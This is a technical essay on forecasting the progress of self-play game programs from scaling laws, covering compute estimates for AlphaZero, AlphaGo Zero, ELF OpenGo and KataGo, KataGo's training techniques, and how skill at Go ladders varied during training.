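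Some training runs show almost no early sign of later improvement. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes language models that solved almost none of their training problems for a long time and then improved abruptly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers an explanation for such plateaus. On problems with many steps, a model that can't yet get every step right earns a reward only through rare lucky guesses, which teach it very little. Meanwhile it keeps improving on shorter problems until it can complete the longer ones, and its reward rises sharply.

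Self-play in Go largely avoids this problem. Every finished game has a winner, and the opponent is as strong as the learner, so even a weak network's games include both wins and losses to learn from. An early KataGo network that would lose nearly every game to ELF OpenGo could still show steady progress against weaker opponents, which is why its early ratings were worth extrapolating.

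## Predicting large runs from small ones

A forecaster who has no early checkpoints from a large run can still learn from smaller runs. Studies since 2021 have found that a program's rating rises by a nearly constant number of Elo points each time its training compute increases tenfold. In the best test so far, a law of this kind forecast runs with 100 times the compute, and its estimate of the compute needed to reach a given rating was off by only about a factor of two. But the gain from each tenfold increase differs more than twofold between games, and the law doesn't show which rating corresponds to human level.

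### The compute frontier

Fitting a scaling law takes many training runs. The researcher trains networks of several sizes, saving checkpoints along the way and recording how much compute each had used. The checkpoints then play each other so that they can be rated on one scale. The researcher keeps only the checkpoints that are stronger than every other checkpoint that used the same compute or less. These form the compute frontier, which shows the best strength reached with each amount of compute. The scaling law is a line fitted to this frontier, and extending it past the largest amount of compute tested gives a forecast.

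The frontier can rise steadily even though every training curve flattens. A small network leads at low budgets because each of its evaluations takes little compute. It then levels off and a larger network overtakes it, and a still larger network later overtakes that one.

Keeping only the best checkpoint at each budget favours lucky runs. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, checked for this by training every agent six times. A frontier built from the averaged curves still followed the same kind of law.

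### Hex: small boards predict larger ones

Jones (2021) applied AlphaZero's method to Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with about 200 networks and 2,800 checkpoints. Draws would compress the ratings, but Hex has none. Jones set perfect play at zero, so an agent's rating measures how far it falls short of perfect play.

On each board, the frontier starts flat at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. It climbs about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute on every board. Each step up in board size, such as from 6×6 to 7×7, multiplies the compute needed to improve on random play by about 4, and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7.

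These figures also imply that a sevenfold shortfall in compute lowers an agent's rating by 500 × log₁₀ 7, or about 420 points, on the sloping part of the line. If compute stays fixed, each step up in board size therefore leaves such an agent about 420 points further from perfect play.

Jones's main result is that performance on small boards predicts performance on larger ones. When Jones fitted the law to small boards only and compared its predictions with results on the rest, the error shrank rapidly with each board size added to the fit. Someone with results for the smaller boards could have estimated the compute needed for perfect play at 9×9 before training any 9×9 agents.

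Extending the law to larger boards is riskier. It implies that perfect play takes 49 times as much compute on an 11×11 board as on 9×9, and about 2,400 times as much on 13×13, but Jones had no perfect player to test this against. A 9×9 board has only 81 points, compared with 361 on a full Go board.

### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law

The Elo formula has an equivalent form in which each player has a strength γ, and the expected score of player A against player B is

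$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}$$

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) credits Toby Ord with a way to picture this. Each player holds γ lottery tickets, and a single draw decides the game. A player with three tickets has a three-quarters chance of beating a player with one.

The Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, *R* = 400 log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises by *k* points for every tenfold increase in compute *C*, then *R* = *k* log₁₀ *C* plus a constant. Setting the two expressions equal gives

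$$\gamma \propto C^{\,k/400}$$

Strength therefore grows as a power of compute. In Hex, *k* is 500 and the exponent is 1.25, so an agent with twice the compute of another is about 2.4 times as strong and has an expected score of 70% against it.

Jones offers a toy model to explain a result of roughly this size. Suppose each player tries as many random strategies as its compute allows, and the player with the best one wins. If one player tries *n* strategies and the other *m*, each of the *n* + *m* is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. In *When Agents Slow Down*, a study of language-model agents, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the spread of the attempts' quality.

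Hex agents gained somewhat more from extra compute than the toy model's blind sampling would, while the agents that Neumann and Gros trained on two other games gained much less.

| Case | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent | Expected score with ten times the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Independent attempts | 400 | 1 | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |

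Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponent is less than half of the one for Hex. They suggest that the difference may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width and they varied only width. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning could change the exponents. A forecast that uses an exponent from another project could be wrong for any of these reasons.

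### How large should the network be?

Neumann and Gros studied Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into an upright grid to get four in a row, and Pentago, in which players aim for five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Their networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons. Each trained for 10,000 steps and used 300 simulations per move. They rated the agents in pools of 1,326 for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

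They first measured the effect of network size alone by training every agent until more compute would have made little difference. Playing strength was proportional to the number of parameters (adjustable weights) raised to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so doubling the number of parameters added about 105 Elo points. In Connect Four, the trend continued until the agents were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

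Next they measured the frontier, where strength grew as compute to the power of 0.55 in both games. They counted only the compute spent on self-play, because updating the network took very little by comparison. Writing *N* for the number of parameters, the two laws are

$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma \propto C^{0.55}$$

If both hold along the frontier, the right-hand sides must grow together, and the best network size for a budget is

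$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.63}$$

With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and the remaining factor of roughly 2.4 should go into more training. The derivation has a gap, because the size law describes fully trained networks, whereas agents on the frontier are still improving quickly. However, the networks on the frontier did grow at very nearly the predicted rate in both games, which supports the derivation.

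This law suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Neumann and Gros estimate that networks up to 100 times larger could have reached a higher rating in the same training time. They see a hint of this in DeepMind's published curves, which have the long flat tails expected of a small network trained well past its most efficient point.

This inference is weak, and Neumann and Gros hedge it themselves. Go, chess and shogi are far larger games, and DeepMind used a different type of network. A fully connected network uses each weight once per evaluation, while most of the weights in AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers are used at all 361 points of the board, so one evaluation takes a few hundred times as much compute per weight. If the best size depends on the compute per evaluation rather than the number of weights, the difference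 in networks could account for the whole gap.

DeepMind may also have had a good reason to prefer small networks, since a larger network leaves time for fewer simulations per move. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four by giving every agent the same compute per move. Strength rose with network size up to a point, but the largest networks fell below the trend because they could hardly search.

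### Trading training for search

Jones also measured how much extra training can reduce the search needed during play. In Hex, an agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search. By the same rule, halving the search requires about 1.8 times as much training compute. The trade-off ends at a single simulation, the minimum amount of search.

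AlphaZero, for example, passed Stockfish using 75 to 100 times as much search per move as in its training games. If the trade-off between training compute and search measured in Hex also held for chess, matching Stockfish with only the training-time search would have taken about 40 to 50 times the training compute, though the real figure could be very different. Matching it this way would also have required a larger network, because AlphaZero's training curve was already nearly flat.

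Other results confirm that both training and search raise ratings substantially, though they don't show how much training equals a given amount of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style program, trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs, that rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with no search. The difference averages about 320 points for each of the five tenfold increases in search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports ratings without tree search of about 2,200 for the first AlphaGo and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so training doesn't explain the whole difference.

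The trade-off between training compute and inference compute also exists outside games. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that, on current evidence, developers should end up using roughly as much compute to train models as to run them.

### When larger networks play worse

A law fitted to small networks is useful only if the trend continues, so it matters why the trend exists. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) proposes an explanation that starts from how often each position occurs in the training games.

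A few positions near the start of the game occur very often, while most occur only once or twice. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position was roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the hundredth most common position occurred about a hundredth as often as the most common. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law and know it from word counts. It arises in board games because every game starts from the same position and the possibilities multiply with each move. Even random play produced a similar pattern.

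The agents learned the common positions best, which is surprising because these tend to come early, when the whole game is still ahead and positions are hardest to evaluate. Larger networks were more accurate, as suggested by a theory of language-model scaling in which networks learn tasks in order of frequency and larger ones have room for more of the rare tasks. When Neumann and Gros varied how random the agents' moves were at play time, the frequency pattern and the exponent for network size changed together, even over a range in which the agents chose equally good moves. This supports a causal link between the two, though they say that no complete theory yet connects position frequencies to Elo.

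The law failed in two other games, checkers and Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from pits on a board. Strength rose with network size as usual, then abruptly began to fall. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros attribute the reversal to how the games end. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left. Many games therefore end in the same few nearly empty boards, and these trivial positions become some of the most common. Larger Oware networks predicted late positions better than small networks did, but early positions worse. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions and then partly forgot them. Search alone can easily solve endings with few pieces, so the network's gains there did little to make up for what it forgot.

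By this account, Go, chess and shogi should all avoid the reversal. A Go board is still crowded at the end, checkmate can come with many pieces left, and captured shogi pieces return to play. The success of larger networks in KataGo's runs fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly in these three games. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, cautions that trends from the smaller games may not carry over to chess and Go. The results from small Oware networks gave no sign of the reversal, which is worrying for a forecaster.

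### A forecast at 100 times the compute

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticize earlier work, including that of Jones and of Neumann and Gros, for not validating its predictions. This is slightly unfair to Jones, who tested predictions from one board size to another. But neither project fitted a law and then trained a much larger agent to see whether the law held.

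Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did this for two single-player games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Their agents learn by trial and error without tree search. The games have no opponent, so the team had to construct an Elo rating. Every agent played the same 1,024 versions of the game, and the agent with the higher score in each version counted as the winner. The team set the rating of random play to zero.

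The team fitted a straight line in log compute to runs with budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then checked it at 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

| Game | Compute beyond the fitted range | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

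The errors of about 80 points at the largest budget are small, but they correspond to errors of more than a factor of two in the compute needed to reach a given score. The fitted slopes are 241 points per tenfold increase in compute for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax. The fitted law predicted that the Starpilot agent would reach 1,312 points with about 46 times the compute of the largest fitted run, but it took 100 times. The Craftax agent similarly needed about 2.3 times the predicted compute. Both forecasts were too optimistic, which might mean that the trends had started to flatten.

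The same kind of line extrapolated much worse when the team fitted it to the average game score, and in Craftax it did not even fit the original data. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement is worth, so the score can jump or stall while skill grows steadily.

In Craftax, where the fit was good overall, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Someone who had stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ would have concluded that larger networks don't help. Between the smallest and largest of these budgets, the agents were learning to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward than fighting, and they stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues think that this freed capacity in the smaller network, which also saw more of the game for the same compute. Because of the reversal, they left out the smallest budget when fitting the Craftax law for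 training settings.

### What a forecaster in 2017 would have needed

None of these laws existed when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, but there was some related evidence. Plaat notes that running the first AlphaGo on a cluster instead of one machine added around 200 Elo points. Fogelson and colleagues point to a 2022 analysis that found ratings rising with the logarithm of compute across decades of chess and Go programs. Most of the data for that analysis was available by 2017. A forecaster could have used it to guess the form of the law, but not the slope for a program that learns from random play.

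The amount of compute needed to reach human level depends heavily on the slope. If a small run ends 1,000 points below the best humans, the program needs 100 times as much compute to catch up at the Hex slope, and about 35,000 times as much at the Connect Four slope.

KataGo's June 2019 run allows a rough check of which slope suits Go. Across its four published ratings, KataGo gained 1,352 points while its estimated training compute grew 256-fold. That averages about 560 points per tenfold increase, close to the figure for Hex. The table starts from KataGo's first rating, −1,276 at day 0.75, and applies each borrowed slope.

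| Slope | Predicted final rating | Compute needed to pass ELF OpenGo, relative to day 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 500 per tenfold | −72 | About 360 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago, 220 per tenfold | −746 | More than 600,000 times |
| Actual | +76 | Between 71 and 256 times |

A single early rating would have given a useful forecast with the Hex slope but a useless one with the other slope, and a forecaster would have had no basis for choosing between them beforehand. The Hex slope may match KataGo's ratings partly by luck, since those ratings come from one run with changing settings rather than from a frontier of many runs.

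A forecaster in 2017 would therefore have had to measure the slope in Go itself, by training several networks of different sizes with AlphaGo Zero's method. Each run would have needed enough compute to play better than random, because smaller runs give no information about the slope. In Hex, that threshold rises with board size. Small boards could have helped to estimate it for Go, as they did for Jones in Hex.

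Using the law to predict when a program would pass human level would still have required a separate estimate of human strength. Jones could measure the distance to perfect play, but nobody knows how far the best Go players are from perfect, and it can't be worked out from a professional's results on a 9×9 board. An error of 100 Elo points in the human level changes the predicted compute by a factor of 1.6 at the Hex slope and 2.8 at the Connect Four slope.

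The forecaster would have needed to know the run's planned budget as well as its settings. Even then, an improvement to the method would have shifted the whole scaling law. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the guest, a former Google robotics researcher, credits KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a strong Go program. At the slope measured for Hex, that equals a gain of 800 Elo points.

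In 2017, only DeepMind had the working method, the chips and opponents with established ratings. Using runs with 1% to 10% of the final run's compute, its researchers could plausibly have predicted the compute needed to pass AlphaGo Lee to within a factor of three or four. Until the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, outsiders didn't know how quickly the method's strength rose with compute or what level it started from, and by then the program had already passed human level.

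## Why the same milestone took hours in one run and months in another

AlphaZero's first Go run passed AlphaGo Lee in 8 hours. KataGo's June 2019 run took up to 7.5 days to pass the best humans, and Leela Zero took about six months. The main reason for this spread is the number of chips. AlphaZero played its training games on 5,000 chips, and KataGo on no more than 24. KataGo's run used the least total computation of the three, because David Wu had found ways for the program to learn more from the same amount of computation.

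### From hours to chip-years

Silver and colleagues generated AlphaZero's games on first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google designed for running neural networks. Four hours of chess training on 5,000 TPUs comes to 20,000 TPU-hours, or about 2.3 years on a single TPU. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

| Run | Level passed | Time | Chips | Chip-hours | Years on one chip |
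|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 5,000 TPUs | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 5,000 TPUs | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 figures | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 5,000 TPUs | 40,000 | 4.6 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 figures | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 5,000 TPUs | 150,000 | 17 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | About 1,600 TPUs (estimated below) | 57,000 | 6.6 |
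| ELF OpenGo, main run | Best humans | 9 days | 2,000 GPUs | 432,000 | 49 |
| KataGo, June 2019 | Best humans, at the latest | 7.5 days | 20, later 28 GPUs | 4,700 | 0.5 |

KataGo's row includes every GPU. Wu used 16 for self-play in the first two days and 24 for the next 5.5, plus four throughout for test matches and training the networks. The total is 2 × 20 + 5.5 × 28, or 194 GPU-days. The other rows leave out the chips that trained the network, which would raise their totals by a few percent at most.

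KataGo's week of training used about an eighth as many chip-hours as AlphaZero used in the 8 hours it took to reach the milestone. On 5,000 GPUs, KataGo's training would have taken less than an hour if the extra parallelism caused no loss of efficiency. ELF OpenGo's nine-day run would have taken 21 months on KataGo's 28 GPUs.

On the same 5,000 TPUs, AlphaZero took 4 hours to pass Stockfish in chess and 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee in Go, largely because a Go game takes much more computation to play. In the 2018 figures, dividing each full run's TPU time by its number of games gives about 4 TPU-seconds per game for chess, 9 for shogi and 40 for Go. AlphaZero played more games before passing Stockfish (about 19 million, assuming an even pace) than it did in its second Go run before passing AlphaGo Lee (15 million).

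Leela Zero has no row because nobody kept a full record of its volunteers' hardware.

### How many chips AlphaGo Zero used

DeepMind did not say how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, but the published figures allow an estimate of how many games ran at once. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, assumes 211 moves a game. At 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games take 13 years of thinking time, so 1,595 games had to run at once to finish in 72 hours. *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020), a lecture slide deck, gives about 8 years of thinking time and 1,000-fold parallelism, which is consistent with games of about 130 moves.

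The blog post then assumes that each game ran on a machine with four TPUs, or 6,380 TPUs in total, but one TPU per game is more likely. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues list 40 milliseconds for the 800 simulations of a training move in chess, or 20,000 simulations a second. In matches, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs. For shogi, the speeds were 10,000 a second in training and 40,000 in matches. The training speeds therefore look like those of a single TPU. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, the same speed as AlphaZero when training on Go with a network of the same size, so its games probably ran on one TPU each too. That would put the total at 1,000 to 1,600 TPUs and cut the blog post's estimate of $3 million for the three-day run to $750,000 or less.

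On this estimate, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee sooner than AlphaGo Zero did mostly because it had more hardware. It took 8 hours instead of 36, a factor of 4.5, but it used about three times as many TPUs. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed only about 1.4 times as many TPU-hours, and AlphaZero's second Go run used more than twice as many TPU-hours as AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero did use four TPUs per game, it needed nearly six times as many TPU-hours as the first AlphaZero run. Tian and colleagues call AlphaZero's speedup remarkable but warn that missing hardware details make the comparison difficult.

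### 41 or 178 TPU-years

Published totals for AlphaZero's full Go run differ by a factor of about four. Wu's paper gives about 41 TPU-years and cites the journal article, but that article lists 5,000 TPUs and 13 days, which comes to 178 TPU-years. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years.

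The larger figure, 178 TPU-years, is almost certainly right. Yamashita's comparison of the two versions lists 140 million games and 200 milliseconds a move for the 2018 run. If each TPU played one game at a time, 178 TPU-years would allow 201 moves a game, a normal length for Go, while 41 TPU-years would allow only 46. Wu's figure of 41 is exactly what 5,000 TPUs use in three days, so it may combine AlphaZero's hardware with the length of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

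The slip doesn't affect Wu's claim that KataGo needed 50 times less compute than ELF OpenGo. Neither total is the compute needed to pass AlphaGo Lee, because the 13-day run reached that point about a tenth of the way through.

### Converting TPUs into GPUs

Silver and colleagues describe a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast at running a network as a Titan V, a high-end GPU of the time, but caution that the two designs are not directly comparable. The Titan V is closely related to the V100 that Facebook and Wu used. By that measure, a TPU-year equals about one GPU-year.

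Facebook got less out of its GPUs. Tian and colleagues report about one move a second from each V100, at 1,600 simulations a move, compared with 2.5 a second for AlphaGo Zero. Wu's test matches point the same way, since ELF OpenGo's engine needed 9 seconds on a V100 for 16,000 simulations, or about 1,800 a second, and a TPU managed 4,000. Some of this gap may come from software. (Tian and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which one TPU kept up with eight V100s, but it timed the training of networks. First-generation TPUs could only run them, so the result must be for a later model.)

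A TPU was therefore equivalent to between 1 and 2.5 V100s. By that conversion, AlphaZero's second Go run would have used 17 to 43 GPU-years up to its crossing, not far below ELF OpenGo's 49. The conversion is too rough to determine which of the two learned more efficiently, especially as they passed different levels. KataGo's advantage is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

### The curves on a compute axis

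On a fixed set of chips, computation is proportional to time, so plotting a curve against TPU-hours instead of hours doesn't change its shape. A logarithmic axis does change the shape, because it gives each doubling the same width. The second half of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run looks almost flat on a graph of hours, but on a logarithmic axis it is a single doubling with a steep climb of about 600 points, roughly twice KataGo's average per doubling. DeepMind made both of its cuts to the learning rate in that period, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

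Wu drew the open programs' ratings on such an axis, with self-play computation measured in evaluations by a 20-block network. By the calendar, KataGo and ELF OpenGo would be close together, at 19 days and about 14, and Leela Zero would trail across more than a year. On Wu's graph, KataGo's curve is far to the left and Leela Zero's is in the middle. ELF OpenGo appears as a single point, at about 50 times the computation KataGo needed for the same rating. The hardware totals agree. Facebook's 2,000 GPUs used about 74 GPU-years up to the final checkpoint, and KataGo's full run used 1.4. (Dividing the two superhuman dates in the table above would give a factor of more than 90, but KataGo on day 7.5 was still 329 points weaker than ELF OpenGo's final network.)

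The comparison with Leela Zero is much rougher. KataGo appears about ten times as efficient, but Wu had to estimate Leela Zero's computation from incomplete data and left out the computation used to generate the ELF OpenGo games that Leela Zero borrowed. The ratings also favour Leela Zero, because every program got the same number of simulations even though each simulation with Leela Zero's last, 40-block networks takes about twice as much computing. On the other hand, the bugs at the start of Leela Zero's run exaggerate KataGo's early lead.

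Wu counts every evaluation as if it used a full 19×19 board, which slightly overstates KataGo's compute because at least half of its training games used smaller boards.

Leela Zero's slow pace may even have helped it in one respect, because spreading a run over many chips makes self-play games lag behind the newest network. GPUs work efficiently only when they evaluate many positions together, so Facebook ran 32 self-play processes on each one. A single game then took about an hour, while training produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, so several newer networks appeared before a game finished. Leela Zero's training was spread over years and suffered less from this lag.

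### AlphaGo Zero's loop against AlphaZero's

ELF OpenGo first copied AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which makes machines wait for each other. The server trained the network for 1,000 steps, then sent the new checkpoint to separate machines for a test match. If the checkpoint passed, every self-play machine discarded its unfinished games and started again with the new network. If it failed, the server waited for more games from the old network before training further.

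AlphaZero's self-play machines load the newest network in the middle of a game instead of waiting for it, so one network may play the opening and another the ending. Tian and colleagues found that this mixing did little harm. Not waiting also gave the network about 1.5 times as many new games for each training step.

The fivefold rise in game output alone could explain the 100–0 result of Facebook's 12-hour test, even if AlphaZero's loop learned no more from each game. A program needs about a 97% chance of winning each game to have even a 5% chance of such a score, so the lead was probably at least 600 points. Five times as many games is 2.3 doublings, which would add about 700 points at KataGo's rate of around 300 points per doubling.

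This kind of saving depends on how much chip time the old system wasted. KataGo ran its test matches alongside self-play, so dropping them would have saved little.

### KataGo's techniques

Wu tested KataGo's methods with two-day ablations, training runs that each leave out one component. They ran up to the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by a 20-block network. In the table, a factor of 1.60 means the complete method reached the same rating with 63% (1/1.60) of the computation.

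| Component left out | Rating points lost | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |

**Ownership and score targets** give the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won, so after a loss it needs many other games to learn which part of the position it evaluated wrongly. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. If it wrongly predicted that a player would keep the upper left corner, the error appears in that corner.

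**Global pooling** carries information across the board. The layers of a Go network normally combine each point only with its immediate neighbours, so information from a far corner has to pass through many layers. KataGo's network calculates averages and maximums over the whole board at several stages and feeds them back to every point. This helps with ko, a repeated capture that a player can often win only by making a threat elsewhere on the board.

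The Go-specific inputs give the network information that AlphaZero's network had to learn, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether a ladder would capture it. The shortcuts are two small rules that save moves at the end of a game.

**Playout cap randomization** varies the amount of search between moves because the network's two outputs need different training data. The network needs many finished games to learn to predict the winner, but these can be quick and slightly weaker. Learning better moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first guess. KataGo at first ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and trained only on positions with the full search. Compared with 600 on every move, the same computation produced 2.7 times as many games and only a third fewer training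 positions. Wu also tried five fixed search sizes from 100 to 600, and the mixture beat all of them.

KataGo also trains its network to **predict the opponent's reply**, with a small weight in the loss. It does this only to make the network learn more from each position, and never uses the prediction to choose a move.

**Forced playouts and target pruning** help the program discover unexpected moves. AlphaZero adds noise so that the search tries unlikely moves, but a good move can look bad after one simulation, and the search may never return to it. KataGo gives each move that it has tried a minimum number of simulations,

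$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

where *P* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the number of simulations so far. A move with a 1% probability gets at least three or four of the first 600. Most of these moves really are bad, and the network would learn to play them if they stayed in its training target. KataGo therefore removes the forced simulations from the target afterwards, unless the search found that the move deserved them.

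The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The four techniques that could apply to other games contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques' effects don't overlap, and each factor comes from a single short run.

Some of the remaining gap between 9 and 50 must come from the small networks KataGo used at first. Playing the same games with 20 blocks from the start would have taken about 1.5 times as much computation, by the evaluation count used earlier for the backtest. ELF OpenGo also trained longer than it needed to, since Tian and colleagues thought half as many steps would have done nearly as well. Those two corrections would raise the 9 to about 28. Wu attributes part of the rest to differences in implementation.

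Wu also suspects that the gains are larger than the ablations show. A technique that always saved the same share of computation would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The three techniques that helped mainly late in the runs (global pooling, the reply prediction and the forced playouts) made the curve steeper, so their benefit in a large run would be greater than a small-scale test would suggest.

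### Cheaper runs in 2026

The small chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* needed 480 GPU-hours of training, and renting the machine cost $43.20. The run used around 100 billion simulations, while AlphaZero ran about 1.4 trillion, at 20,000 a second on each TPU, before it passed Stockfish. The results are far from equivalent, because the small program earned its rating of 3,251 in matches where Stockfish 13 could search at most 200,000 positions a move, while AlphaZero's opponent searched tens of millions a second. The small program is probably stronger than any human when it searches 100,000 positions a move, but nobody has tested it against one.

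Some of its efficiency gains came from KataGo's techniques, including global pooling and starting with a small network before moving to a larger one. Playout cap randomization, which uses quick searches for some moves so that more games can be finished, did not bring the same benefit in chess. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to predict, so the extra games helped less. The quick searches also used 43% of the search effort on positions from which the network did not learn moves.

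Other ideas improved an intermediate measure without improving the player. A system that learned which positions needed more search matched the choices of a deep search more closely, but programs trained with it ended up 60 to 100 points weaker. Another idea skipped 14% of the simulations but made each training cycle only 3% faster, because most of the search it saved had been running in parallel with other work. The $43.20 excludes all of these experiments, so it covers only repeating a known method, and finding that method cost more.

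Tsai and colleagues changed where training games begin. AlphaZero always starts from the opening position, so a strong program spends most of its time on positions it already understands. Their method looks for positions with high regret, defined for a position *s* at move *t* of a game that ends at move *T* as

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i)-z\right)^2$$

*V* is the search's estimate of the result after its chosen move, and *z* is the actual result. Regret is high when the program stayed wrong about the outcome for much of the remaining game. The method stores such positions and starts new games from them until the program has learned to handle them. A small addition to the network also looks for positions likely to have high regret among those that were searched but never reached in play. It learns to rank positions by regret, because most have almost none and exact values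 proved hard to predict.

Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this method gained an average of 77 Elo points over AlphaZero. At the slope Jones measured for Hex, the same gain would take about 1.4 times the training compute, which is similar to the effect of one of KataGo's techniques. An older method that restarted from stored positions at random did slightly worse than plain AlphaZero. The new method also raised the score of a 9×9 Go program that had almost stopped improving from 69.3% to 78.2% against KataGo, a gain of about 80 Elo points. Further training with AlphaZero or the older method did not improve the program. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a full-size Go board.

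### What more chips and better methods do to a forecast

With more chips, a system can reach a milestone sooner, but the total computation needed stays the same, apart from losses from splitting up the work. KataGo went from strong amateur play on day 0.75 to about the level of the best humans on day 3.5, using some 67 GPU-days. The same progress would take more than two months on one GPU and less than 20 minutes on 5,000 GPUs in perfect parallel, though a system like Facebook's, with games lasting an hour, could not go that fast. People would have thousands of times longer to notice and respond in the one-GPU run than in the 5,000-GPU run.

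A forecaster who knows how many chips a run will use can easily correct for this. Outsiders did not have that number for AlphaGo Zero, so even a perfect forecast of the computation needed would not have given them the date.

A better method reduces the computation needed to reach a milestone, and training curves from older methods don't show by how much. In early 2019, the best-documented figure for training a network to ELF OpenGo's final level was 74 GPU-years. At that rate, 27 GPUs would have needed 2.7 years, but KataGo took 19 days. A forecaster who had also seen Wu's two-day ablations and applied the 9.1-fold speedup they implied would have predicted about 110 days, nearly six times the actual time.

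## Skills that did not rise with the overall rating

A steadily rising rating does not show when a program will acquire a particular skill, or whether it ever will. At the end of its training, ELF OpenGo still misplayed a sequence that human beginners learn early. KataGo was already far stronger than any professional when researchers found a kind of position that amateurs handle easily but KataGo did not. Some skills did appear on a regular schedule, but researchers found this only by testing those skills separately.

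### Ladders

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A ladder starts when an attack leaves a group with only one empty point next to it. The defender extends the group and gains a second, the attacker fills one of the two, and the defender has to extend again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. If it meets another of the defender's stones on the way, the group escapes and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the first move was good. A human beginner can work out the result because every move is forced.

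AlphaGo Zero's late grasp of ladders surprised Silver and colleagues, but they don't give an hour or an error rate for it.

Tian and colleagues measured ladder skill throughout ELF OpenGo's main run. They had put the prototype on a public server where Go programs play each other, and they collected 100 games with ladders from that server. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections, and counted how often each checkpoint chose a losing move.

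The error rate fluctuated widely. It tended to fall while the learning rate stayed constant, rise after each of the two cuts, and then fall again. The self-play Elo kept its upward trend through both cuts, so it gave no sign that ladder play had got worse. Errors remained at the end of the run. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations a move generally reduced them but did not remove them. (The test shows how the program handled difficult ladders, but not how often ladders cost it a game.)

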